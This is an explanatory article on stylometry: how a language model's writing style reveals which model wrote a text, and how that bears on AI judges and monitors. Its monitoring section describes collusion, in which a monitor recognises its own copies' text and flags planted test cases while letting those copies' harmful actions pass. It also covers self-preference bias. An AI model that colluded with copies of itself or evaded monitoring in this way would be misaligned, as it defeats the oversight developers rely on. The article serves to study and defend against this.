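# Stylometry and self-recognition in language models: how a model's style can lead to biased judging and collusion, and how far disguising the style helps

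## Authorship analysis and AI systems that check other AI systems

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to infer who wrote a text. Literary scholars apply it to plays of disputed authorship, and forensic linguists apply it to anonymous documents. The evidence is small habits, such as favoring certain common words, punctuating in a particular way or typically using a certain sentence structure. In *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of the field, Wang (2023) takes an author's style to be the choices a writer makes repeatedly across texts. Wang leaves open how stable those choices are when the topic or occasion changes.

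The same methods apply when the writer is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This matters for safety because developers use language models to check the work of other language models, and the checker is often the same model as the writer. If a checker can recognize its own text by the style and is more lenient as a result, the check is less reliable than it appears.

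### Attribution and verification

Attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, which consists of a target text $t$, a set of candidates $\{a_1, \ldots, a_n\}$, and a sample of texts known to be by each candidate. The true author is always on the list in a closed set but may be missing in an open set, and the method then has to detect this. Verification means deciding whether a single candidate wrote $t$.

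Suppose an analyst has samples from three language models and receives an unsigned essay that a fourth model wrote. A closed-set method will still attribute the essay to one of the three because, as *Same or Different?* (2023) points out, it only picks the most likely author on the list. An open-set method can also reject every candidate, commonly when even the best one scores below a threshold. Setting that threshold is difficult because it has to work for texts of different lengths and topics, whereas a closed-set method only compares scores for a single text. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore put the scores on a common scale first.

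Verification is often the better choice when the analyst knows only some of the possible authors. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes it as a way to break one question with many possible answers into several yes-or-no questions. But a "no" does not reveal the real author, as *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out about student programs. That paper also warns that a high attribution score may come partly from a closed list of candidates and not only from a strong trace of the author. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three candidates but 2% of the time with fifty.

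Experiments on language models use both verification and closed-set questions. In a verification question, such as "Did you write this?", the model is both the analyst and the candidate author. "Which of these two texts did you write?" is a closed-set question with two options, so random guessing is right half the time. Accuracy on one type of question therefore can't be used to infer accuracy on the other.

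Wang also lists conditions a text should meet before anyone tries to identify its author. It should have a single author and be long enough, and the reference samples should resemble it in topic, genre and period. Editing by another person or by a language model changes the evidence. The output of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can easily fail these conditions. A code change may be a few lines long, follow the conventions of an existing project and include passages the agent copied from elsewhere.

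### How a language model writes, and what perplexity measures

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and by "the" with a probability of 0.33. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities more or less even. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. The probabilities also depend on training, first on a vast body of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally on pairs of responses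 in which one is labelled "better". Models trained on different data at these stages end up with different probabilities. Each draw is random, but over many draws each model produces certain words and constructions at its own characteristic rates, which stylometry can measure.

The same probabilities also make it possible to score a text that already exists. Instead of drawing tokens, the analyst feeds the text to the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number, which is low when the model finds the text predictable:

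$$\text{Perplexity}(w_{1:n}) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})} \right)^{1/n}$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token, $w_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The $n$-th root corrects for length, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token.

If a model gives the four tokens "Here is the answer" probabilities of 0.25, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.625, their product is 0.0625, the inverse is 16, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. If a second model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the product is 0.0016, the inverse is 625, and the perplexity is 5. Roughly speaking, the first model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and the second as if it were choosing among five. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) stress that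 perplexity depends on both the text and the model. They also caution that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, which this example assumes.

Perplexity can be used to attribute a text to its author. Wang describes a family of methods in which the analyst builds a small language model of each candidate author and names the candidate whose model has the lowest cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) on the text. When the candidates are themselves language models, anyone with access to their probabilities can score the text under each one without building new models.

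A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the tokens came from its own probabilities. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) relays a proposed explanation that AI judges may favor their own text because they give higher scores to text with low perplexity. Low perplexity alone is still weak evidence of authorship, because a stock phrase is predictable to almost any model, and because the checker sees the text after a different prompt from the writer's, which changes the probabilities. A model asked for a verdict in words also does not look up its own perplexity score, so only experiments can show whether the verdict depends on it.

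### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of models, which may include its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the practice as evaluating the outputs of "other (or the same)" models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using LLM judges for chatbots, whose open-ended answers are slow and expensive for people to grade. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the procedure as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate answers and $R$ is the result. With one candidate the result is usually a score, with two it is a choice between them, and with more it can be a ranking. The judge's prompt contains the user's question, the candidate answers and the criteria, and sometimes, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, a reference answer.

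In a typical comparison, the prompt labels the answers "A" and "B" and does not name the models that wrote them. A judge that consistently favours its own answers under these conditions must be responding to something in the answers themselves. That could be their style, but it could also be their quality or the judge's agreement with their claims.

Developers combine judges' verdicts to rank models in benchmarks, and they also use judges in training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) mentions learning from AI feedback, in which a judge's preferences provide a training signal. One common method uses a reward model, a function $R_\phi(q, a)$ that learns from pairs of better and worse answers to score any answer $a$ to a question $q$. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with higher scores. Bias is probably more harmful in training than in a benchmark, where it misleads people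 who read the ranking, because it changes the next model, which may drift toward whatever the judge favours.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, add two more uses: self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, and constitutional AI, a training method in which a model assesses answers against written principles. They observe that when a model evaluates its own output, its neutrality is in question. However, Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, point out that even the same model receives different prompts as a writer and as a judge, and does not behave in exactly the same way in both roles.

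### Monitors and untrusted monitoring

A monitor is a model that reviews another model's actions and flags suspicious ones. The action might be a code change, a command or an email to someone outside the company. Often the monitor gives a risk score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the action or sends it to a person. Khullar and colleagues note that one model often does both jobs, as when a coding agent reviews its own changes or an assistant decides whether its own proposed actions are safe.

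Untrusted monitoring is monitoring by a model that may itself be unsafe, often a copy of the model it watches. Developers might use such a monitor because it is more capable than the models they trust. An older, weaker model may be trustworthy but unable to follow a stronger model's code well enough to notice a deliberately planted flaw. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which considers how a developer could argue that a model is not covertly pursuing its own aims, describes a monitor that runs on the same underlying model as the agent. Such a monitor is much better at detecting malicious behaviour, but whatever makes the agent unsafe may make the monitor unsafe too.

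The concern is collusion, which roughly means that the monitor fails to do its job because of its relation to the model it checks. Khullar and colleagues relay one version of the hypothesis, in which a monitor does not report a malicious action because it infers that another copy of itself took the action outside an evaluation.

Style matters most for the second half of that inference. A monitor that watches only its own copies could guess the author from the set-up, without any stylometry. But a developer testing the monitor will plant harmful actions to see whether it reports them, and may take those actions from other models or from people. If the monitor can tell the planted text from its copies' text, it could report every test case and still let its copies' harmful actions through.

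### From a fingerprint to bad work that passes

For a model's style to end in a failed check, five things have to be true:

1. The text carries a fingerprint, a set of regularities from which the writer's identity can be inferred.
2. The checker can read that fingerprint.
3. The checker identifies the fingerprint as its own, or as that of its family (other models from the same laboratory or model line).
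4. The checker's verdict changes as a result.
5. The change lets bad work pass.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A statistical classifier trained on thousands of labelled samples may detect stylistic patterns that a judge with two short answers in its prompt cannot. A checker may distinguish two writers correctly and still mistake the other writer's text for its own. Under Panickssery and colleagues' definitions of self-recognition and self-preference, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, perhaps because the text happens to meet the model's standards of quality.

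A changed verdict may also do no harm. Suppose a monitor scores risk from 0 to 10 and the system blocks anything above 5. If recognition lowers a score from 9 to 7, the system still blocks the action, but a drop from 6 to 4 lets it through. For judges, Mahbub and Feng call self-preference harmful only when the competing answer is objectively better, so measuring the harm requires tasks with known right answers.

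The whole chain is less certain than any of its links. If each link held in 80% of cases, given the ones before it, all five would hold in about 33%. But a checker can also reach a lenient verdict without using style at all. Khullar and colleagues test for this by keeping an action fixed and changing only whether it appears in the user's message or as the model's own earlier output. The wording is identical in both cases, so disguising the style would not remove any difference between the verdicts.

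A defence can act at any step between a writer's style and the checker's bias or collusion. Stylometric defences make the writer harder to recognise, either by rewriting a text to remove traces of its writer or by giving all texts a common form. Mahbub and Feng reason that a judge is less likely to favour its own answer if it cannot tell which one that is. Developers can also leave the text unchanged and instead choose a checker from another laboratory, train the checker to ignore authorship, or supplement it with software tests and human review. These alternatives avoid a drawback of rewriting, which is that a paraphrase that removes the writer's habits may also remove a suspicious detail that a monitor needs to see.

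## Which features of a text reveal the model that wrote it

To test whether a text reveals the model that wrote it, researchers send the same prompts to several models, turn each answer into a list of numbers, and train a classifier on answers whose author they know. They then count how often the classifier picks the right model for new answers. Accuracy above chance means that the models' answers differ systematically. To find out which features differ, researchers can hide part of the text, such as the punctuation, from the classifier and see how far the accuracy drops.

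### Turning a text into numbers

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) uses four groups of features. The simplest group describes layout and length with 25 counts and ratios. These include the number of words, sentences, paragraphs, headings, list items and line breaks, the number of commas, colons and other marks, and the share of two-word and three-word sequences that repeat. None of these features identifies which words the model chose.

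The stylometric group describes vocabulary and grammar. It includes the average word length, the share of the vocabulary that occurs only once, and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so the group also includes averages of this ratio over windows of 10 and 50 words. It also includes the share of function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which hold a sentence together and have little meaning of their own. According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), function words reveal an author because they occur everywhere, the topic affects them only weakly, and writers cannot easily control how often they use them.

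To capture sentence structure, a program labels every word with its part of speech, so "The answer seems simple" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective. It then counts how often each sequence of one, two or three labels appears, and these counts are the features. If a model often puts two adjectives before a noun, the habit will show up in the counts whether the model writes about cooking or tax law.

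The lexical group records the wording itself as n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ neighbouring words or characters. Modarres and colleagues use single words, pairs of words, and strings of three to five characters, which also pick up word endings and parts of phrases. A weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives more weight to n-grams that few texts contain. In its basic form the weight is

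$$w = \text{tf} \times \log \frac{N}{\text{df}}$$

where $\text{tf}$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in this answer, $N$ is the number of answers in the collection, and $\text{df}$ is the number of answers that contain the n-gram. In a collection of 1,000 answers, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. A phrase that occurs in only ten gets about 4.6 for each use. Software usually softens this formula so that common words keep some weight.

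The semantic group is an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a neural network computes from the whole answer. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, but the numbers also reflect wording and layout, so the name "semantic" is a little misleading. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the embedding became less useful for attribution when they removed formatting that didn't affect the meaning.

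### Burrows's Delta with two candidate models

Function words are enough for a simple method of attribution called Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, set out the steps. The analyst measures how often each of the most frequent words occurs in each text, and then rescales these frequencies into z-scores, which express how far a text lies from the average of the collection in standard deviations. Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of two texts, $X$ and $Y$:

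$$\Delta(X, Y) = \frac{|z_1(X) - z_1(Y)| + \cdots + |z_n(X) - z_n(Y)|}{n}, \qquad z_i(X) = \frac{p_i(X) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words the analyst counts, $p_i(X)$ is the frequency of word $i$ in text $X$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency across the collection. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that the means cancel in the subtraction. Each word then contributes $|p_i(X) - p_i(Y)| / \sigma_i$, so the analyst can see which words account for the distance.

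Suppose an analyst counts three function words to work out whether model A or model B wrote an unsigned text. The frequencies in this invented example are per 1,000 words.

| Word | Unsigned text | Model A | Model B | Standard deviation | Contribution for A | Contribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 58 | 46 | 55 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| and | 28 | 26 | 33 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| but | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

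The distance to model A is (1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7, and the distance to model B is (0.3 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.1, so Delta picks model A. Without the rescaling, it would pick model B, because the raw differences add up to 15 for A and only 12 for B. Most of A's 15 comes from "the", whose frequency varies a lot from text to text. The rarer word "but" varies little, so a gap of 4 in "but" is stronger evidence than a gap of 12 in "the". Evert and colleagues saw the same effect in a collection of German novels, where words beyond the hundred most frequent hardly affected the result when the rescaling was left out.

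Delta in this form is a closed-set method, and it needs a fairly long text. In a 300-word answer, one extra "but" raises the word's frequency by 3.3 per 1,000, which is more than one and a half standard deviations in this example. Analysts reduce this noise by counting hundreds of different words instead of three, but a judge reading a short answer still has much less evidence than a scholar reading a novel.

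### What remains after stripping and paraphrasing

Modarres and colleagues measured how well each group of features identifies the model that wrote a text, and how well it still does so after the text is changed. They gave the same 799 prompts, most of them open-ended, to one model from each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT). Their classifier was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and they tested it only on prompts not used in training. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

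They then removed evidence in three cumulative steps. The first cut words from both ends of an answer, 15 from each end if it was longer than 50 words, to remove stock openings and closings. The second removed headings, list markers, bold type and other formatting. The third put everything in lower case and deleted punctuation, symbols and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences or the whole answer, then applied all three steps to the paraphrases. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for a classifier that used all four groups at once.

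| Version of the text | Layout and length | Vocabulary and grammar | Word and character n-grams | Embedding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Ends removed | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Punctuation and capitals also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| One third paraphrased | 50.9 | 58.2 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
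| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| One third paraphrased, then stripped | 24.5 | 46.5 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Wording is the strongest single source of evidence. On the original answers, n-grams alone are almost as accurate as all the features together. Stripping lowers their accuracy by only 12 points but halves that of the layout features. Paraphrasing lowers n-gram accuracy by another 12 points but leaves the layout features at 48%, probably because the paraphraser had instructions to keep the organisation of paragraphs and lists and to stay close to the original length.

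Stripping and paraphrasing therefore remove mostly different evidence. Stripping alone lowers the combined classifier's accuracy by about 14 points, full paraphrasing alone by about 10, and both together by about 26, slightly more than the sum. A developer who uses only one of them leaves much of the identifying evidence in the text. Even after both, the combined classifier is right 56% of the time, more than four times the rate expected from guessing.

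Some of what remains may be content, such as which points a model chooses to make. To isolate such choices, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each embedding, which removes what the answers share because they respond to the same prompt. Accuracy rose from 66% to 84% on the original answers, and from 42% to 59% on the paraphrased and stripped ones. This method needs an answer from every candidate, which an analyst with a single text does not have. A judge comparing two answers to the same question has a little of this advantage because it can see how they differ.

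### Wording or layout

Other experiments support the finding that wording matters most, though their results on layout conflict. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to identify which of five chat systems wrote an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 answers from each system, the model correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

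The classifier was 95.1% accurate on text without punctuation and formatting, and still 88.9% accurate when the words of each answer were also shuffled into random order, which leaves only which words occur and how often. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%. A much simpler classifier using only TF-IDF weights of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%, and its most useful phrases were plain ones. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other systems, which is the kind of difference that Burrows's Delta measures.

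In another test, Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only the markdown, the symbols that chat systems use for headings, lists and bold type. The classifier still got 73.1% right. Modarres and colleagues got 52% from layout, but the two results are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues had five candidates instead of eight and about fifteen times as many training answers per model, and their classifier used the position of each heading and list, not just the number of them.

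Layout was an even more accurate guide in a study of product and company recommendations. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, identified five deployed systems with 95.8% accuracy from 24 formatting statistics, such as the rate of list markers and average sentence length. Character n-grams reached 97.8%. But Żatuchin warns that such statistics also reflect how the researcher collected the answers. In this collection, only some prompts asked for sources, and a limit on output length cut off most of one system's answers in mid-sentence. To reduce the effect of these cuts, Żatuchin used only the first 800 characters of each answer. When tested on answers collected differently, with web search switched on, the classifier recognised none of the 120 from Grok. The Grok version may also have changed, but whatever the cause, near-perfect accuracy under one set-up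 is weak evidence of accuracy under another.

A classifier can still usually identify which model wrote a text when the model was asked to write plainly. Sun and colleagues told four smaller open models to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting, and their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With a limit of one paragraph and 100 words, accuracy was 93.0%.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers of the five chat systems. Their classifier's accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on translations into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. They conclude that meaning plays a larger role than the exact choice of words. The paraphrase and translation results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because both kinds of rewriting can keep the original lists and headings. In the experiment by Modarres and colleagues, layout survived paraphrasing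 almost intact. Accuracy fell by far the most on the summaries, which lose the layout but also much of the content. The classifier was also trained on rewritten answers, so it could learn what each system's text looks like after GPT-4o mini rewrites it. A classifier trained only on the original answers would probably be less accurate on the rewritten text.

### Short answers and narrow tasks

Longer texts are easier to attribute to the model that wrote them. Modarres and colleagues tested excerpts from answers that they had already paraphrased and stripped. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or the middle, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full answers, which were all at least 400 words long. Original answers are easier to attribute. Sun and colleagues found that the first token of an answer was enough for roughly 50% accuracy among five chat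 systems, because the systems tend to open with different words.

The task matters at least as much. Modarres and colleagues trained the combined classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks. It was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice, 88% on creative writing and 85% on explanations, but only 36% on rewriting a given passage and 39% on combining a set of source notes into one text. When the prompt dictates the content, less is left to the model, and its answer looks more like other models' answers.

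Even so, some models remained recognisable. The classifier identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites and all 40 of the texts it wrote from source notes, compared with 12.5% and 15% for GPT-4.1. These percentages count only the texts that each model wrote, so a classifier that guessed "Claude" too often would also score well on Claude's texts. Much of what a monitor reads is more like these narrow tasks than like an essay. An agent that fixes a bug or fills in a form has little room for style, so accuracy on open-ended answers probably overstates how recognisable its work is.

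### Sizes, students and fine-tuned copies

Models from the same laboratory write more alike than models from different ones, but a classifier can still tell them apart better than chance. Modarres and colleagues tested pairs of related models, where guessing is right half the time. Their combined classifier's accuracy was between 61% and 72% for six pairs of Llama models, 62% for Qwen3 8B against 14B, 79% for GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two versions of Mistral Small. After full paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy on the Llama pairs fell to between 55% and 60%, close to guessing. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, and it was right 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

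This gap between families and versions suggests that a checker might recognize a text as coming from its own family without identifying which member wrote it. That could be enough for collusion if the checker is lenient toward the whole family.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", but the two remain distinguishable. Modarres and colleagues told a Llama student from its teacher 75% of the time, a Gemma student 78%, and a Mistral student 99.6%. After full paraphrasing and stripping, the figures were 66%, 63% and 83%. Training data can also pass on a style. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

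The finest comparison concerns a single model before and after a little extra training. Modarres and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small update $\Delta W$ to add to them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics problems and then scaled the update:

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha \, \Delta W$$

The update's strength, $\alpha$, ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which applies the full update. Across seven strengths between 0.05 and 1, stronger updates made the new model easier to tell from the original. On average, n-grams separated the two 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Telling each strength from the one just below it was much harder, at 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. If a developer fine-tunes a copy of an agent to monitor it, the monitor's style would therefore differ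 slightly from the agent's, but the difference may be too small to stop the monitor from treating the agent's text as familiar.

Changing only how a model samples tokens has very little effect on its style. When Sun and colleagues generated answers from one Llama model with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell any two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time. Adjusting the temperature therefore does little to hide a model's identity.

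### Attribution by likelihood

The methods so far compare features of the text. An analyst could instead score the text by the probabilities each candidate model assigns to it, but the companies behind most leading models do not release these in full. An analyst can use an open model as a proxy and compute statistics such as the average log-probability of the tokens, their rank among the proxy's predictions, or the uncertainty of those predictions. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that such statistics work well only if the proxy's probabilities are close to those of the model that wrote the text. They correct the proxy with examples of how the source model continues similar passages. Using one corrected proxy per candidate, they reach an average accuracy of 84% in closed-set attribution.

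*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a method that models each candidate family separately. For each family, ATLAS trains a small LoRA update to an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on that family's texts. Each resulting version learns only to predict the next token in those texts, not to identify the author. To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through every version and records the probability each one gives to each token.

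If we pick the version under which the whole text is most probable, one odd token can decide the result. Suppose a text has five tokens. Version A gives each of the first four a probability of 0.5, and version B gives each of them 0.25. The fifth token is a rare name with a probability of 0.001 under A and 0.5 under B. The whole text is then about 31 times more probable under B, even though A predicted four of the five tokens better.

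ATLAS limits the influence of any single token by scoring each family $k$ on each token $y_t$ separately:

$$r_{k,t} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left( \frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\, 1 \right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_k(y_t)$ is the probability of the token under family $k$'s version, given the tokens before it, and the product runs over all the rival families. The score is 1 if no rival predicted the token better, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The constant $T$ controls how much a bad prediction lowers the score. With $T = 1$, version A in the example scores 1 on four tokens and 0.002 on the fifth, an average of 0.80. Version B scores 0.5 on four tokens and 1 on the fifth, an average of 0.60, so A now wins. ATLAS averages these scores over all tokens and over four values of $T$, and picks the family with the highest average.

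Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The prompts asked for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings or lists, so layout could hardly help identify the model. They trained on one version of each model family and on four kinds of text (news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews). In each row of the table, the best rival is the most accurate of nine other methods.

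| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same model versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New kinds of text (patents and forum questions) | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Newer model versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New kinds of text and newer versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Several methods are almost perfect under familiar conditions, so that test cannot show which of them is best. ATLAS loses less than 2 points on a new kind of text, 15 on newer model versions, and 25 when both change. A model family's style is apparently stable enough for a classifier to recognise it across topics, but it changes noticeably from one release to the next, so anyone who attributes text in practice has to keep collecting new samples.

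The errors were also skewed towards Claude. With both changes, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude, while still recognising more than 92% of Claude's own. A model that checks texts for its own style could likewise mistake other models' writing for its own. Mixed authorship is a separate difficulty. On another benchmark, of seven open models, ATLAS scored only 42% when the models had revised and continued text by people.

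Ko and colleagues also gave ATLAS texts from six distilled models whose teachers are publicly known. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates, it attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right teacher. Students differ from their teachers, but a student can still resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other family. Several commercial models whose training is not public also had a clear nearest family. ATLAS attributed 85% of the texts from Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. Such a resemblance does not prove distillation, particularly with only three families to choose from. But a developer who picks a checker from another laboratory to avoid a shared style may get less difference in style than they expect.

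### Program code

Monitors often read code, which can also reveal the model that wrote it. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy in choosing among 20 models, where guessing gives 5%, and cites an earlier result of 94.5% for C programs by five models. Comments, which models write in ordinary sentences, explain only a little of this accuracy. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), removing comments from C code lowers the accuracy of four classifiers by only about 2 to 3 points. The rest of the signal must come from the code itself, for example from names, spacing or program structure. Accuracy is probably lower for small changes to an existing project.

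### What a classifier's accuracy can tell

Every result in this section comes from a classifier built to tell models apart. Each classifier had from several hundred to about 30,000 labelled texts per candidate model and chose from a fixed list of candidates. An LLM judge normally has neither. In Sun and colleagues' test on four open models, cutting the training set to 10 samples lowered their classifier's accuracy from 96% to 40%.

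High accuracy therefore proves that a text contains a signal, but not that a language model detects it, associates it with itself, or judges differently because of it. Researchers have to ask a model to find out whether it can name the source of a text. Low accuracy does not prove safety either, because a classifier can miss evidence. On the same texts from newer models, the method of Sun and colleagues was right 72% of the time and ATLAS 84%. A developer who rewrites texts until one classifier fails has shown only that this classifier fails, since the judge may be using other features.

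## How accurate forensic authorship analysis is

Researchers spent decades measuring how well style identifies human writers before they turned to language models. Reported accuracies range from about 20% to nearly 100%, and much of that difference comes from how hard the test is. A test is harder if there are many candidate authors, the texts are short, the known and unknown texts differ in topic or genre, or the true author may be missing from the list.

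### From two candidates to 100,000

Koppel, Schler and Argamon say in *Authorship Attribution* (2013) that accuracy is very close to 100% when there are two candidates and plenty of writing by each. They add that forensic cases are rarely like this. There may be thousands of suspects, the writer may not be one of them, and both the unsigned text and the suspects' writing samples may be short.

Koppel and colleagues tried three somewhat harder tests. One used a year of emails between Koppel and Schler, some of them a single word long. Another used 500-word passages by nine American and English authors, with one book by each author for training and another for testing. The third used blog posts by 20 people, with an average length of about 250 words. A classifier that counted common words and short character strings was right about 80% of the time or more on all three. That is a much better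 result for the blogs than for the emails, because guessing would be right 5% of the time with 20 candidates and 50% with two.

Koppel and colleagues then tested 10,000 bloggers, using 2,000 words of known text and a separate 500-word sample from each. They counted how often each text contained certain strings of up to four characters, and matched each sample to the blogger whose known text had the most similar counts. This method picked the right blogger for 46% of 1,000 samples, compared with 0.01% for guessing. They still call it inadequate for forensic use, and in a real case more than half of the people it named would be wrong.

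To reduce these errors, the method can answer "Don't Know". It repeats the comparison 100 times, each time with a random 40% of the features, and names a blogger only if the same one comes first in more than 90 rounds. The true author should stay the best match whichever features are used, while a wrong candidate should match well only on some of them. With 1,000 candidates, 93.2% of the names it gave were right (its precision), and it named the right author for 39.3% of the samples (its recall). Out of 1,000 samples, that means 393 correct names, about 29 wrong ones, and about 578 samples with no answer.

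*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested classifiers on up to 100,000 candidate authors. In a blog post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan gives an example of the kind of habit involved: people differ in how often they use "since" rather than "because", though the two words are nearly interchangeable. The classifiers named the right author in just over 20% of cases and had the right one among their top 20 guesses in about 35%. A list of 20 names can help an investigator who has other ways to check them, but it would be weak evidence against any one person on it. When a classifier could decline to answer, its precision rose to over 80%, but its recall fell by about half.

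### The Federalist Papers

The field's most famous result, on who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, has no accuracy figure. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays on the proposed US constitution under the shared name "Publius". According to *Inference and Disputed Authorship*, the 1964 book by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, 12 of the 77 essays first published in newspapers were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison, and the two may have written another three together. Mosteller and a colleague, Frederick Williams, had earlier tried and failed to tell the two men apart by sentence length.

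Common words distinguished Hamilton's essays from Madison's. Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison, according to Nerbonne's (2007) *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a new edition of Mosteller and Wallace's book. Mosteller and Wallace used essays of known authorship to estimate how often each man used such words. They then calculated how probable the word counts in a disputed essay would be if Hamilton had written it and if Madison had. Most words are weak evidence individually, so they multiplied the probability ratios for many words. If one word's count is three times as probable if Madison wrote the essay, a second's is twice as probable and a third's is four times as probable, the combined evidence favours Madison by 24 to 1.

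Multiplication is valid only if the words occur independently. If a writer who uses one of them tends to use the others too, 24 to 1 is too high. Nerbonne credits Mosteller and Wallace with checking how far their data violated this assumption and correcting for it, which many later researchers have not done.

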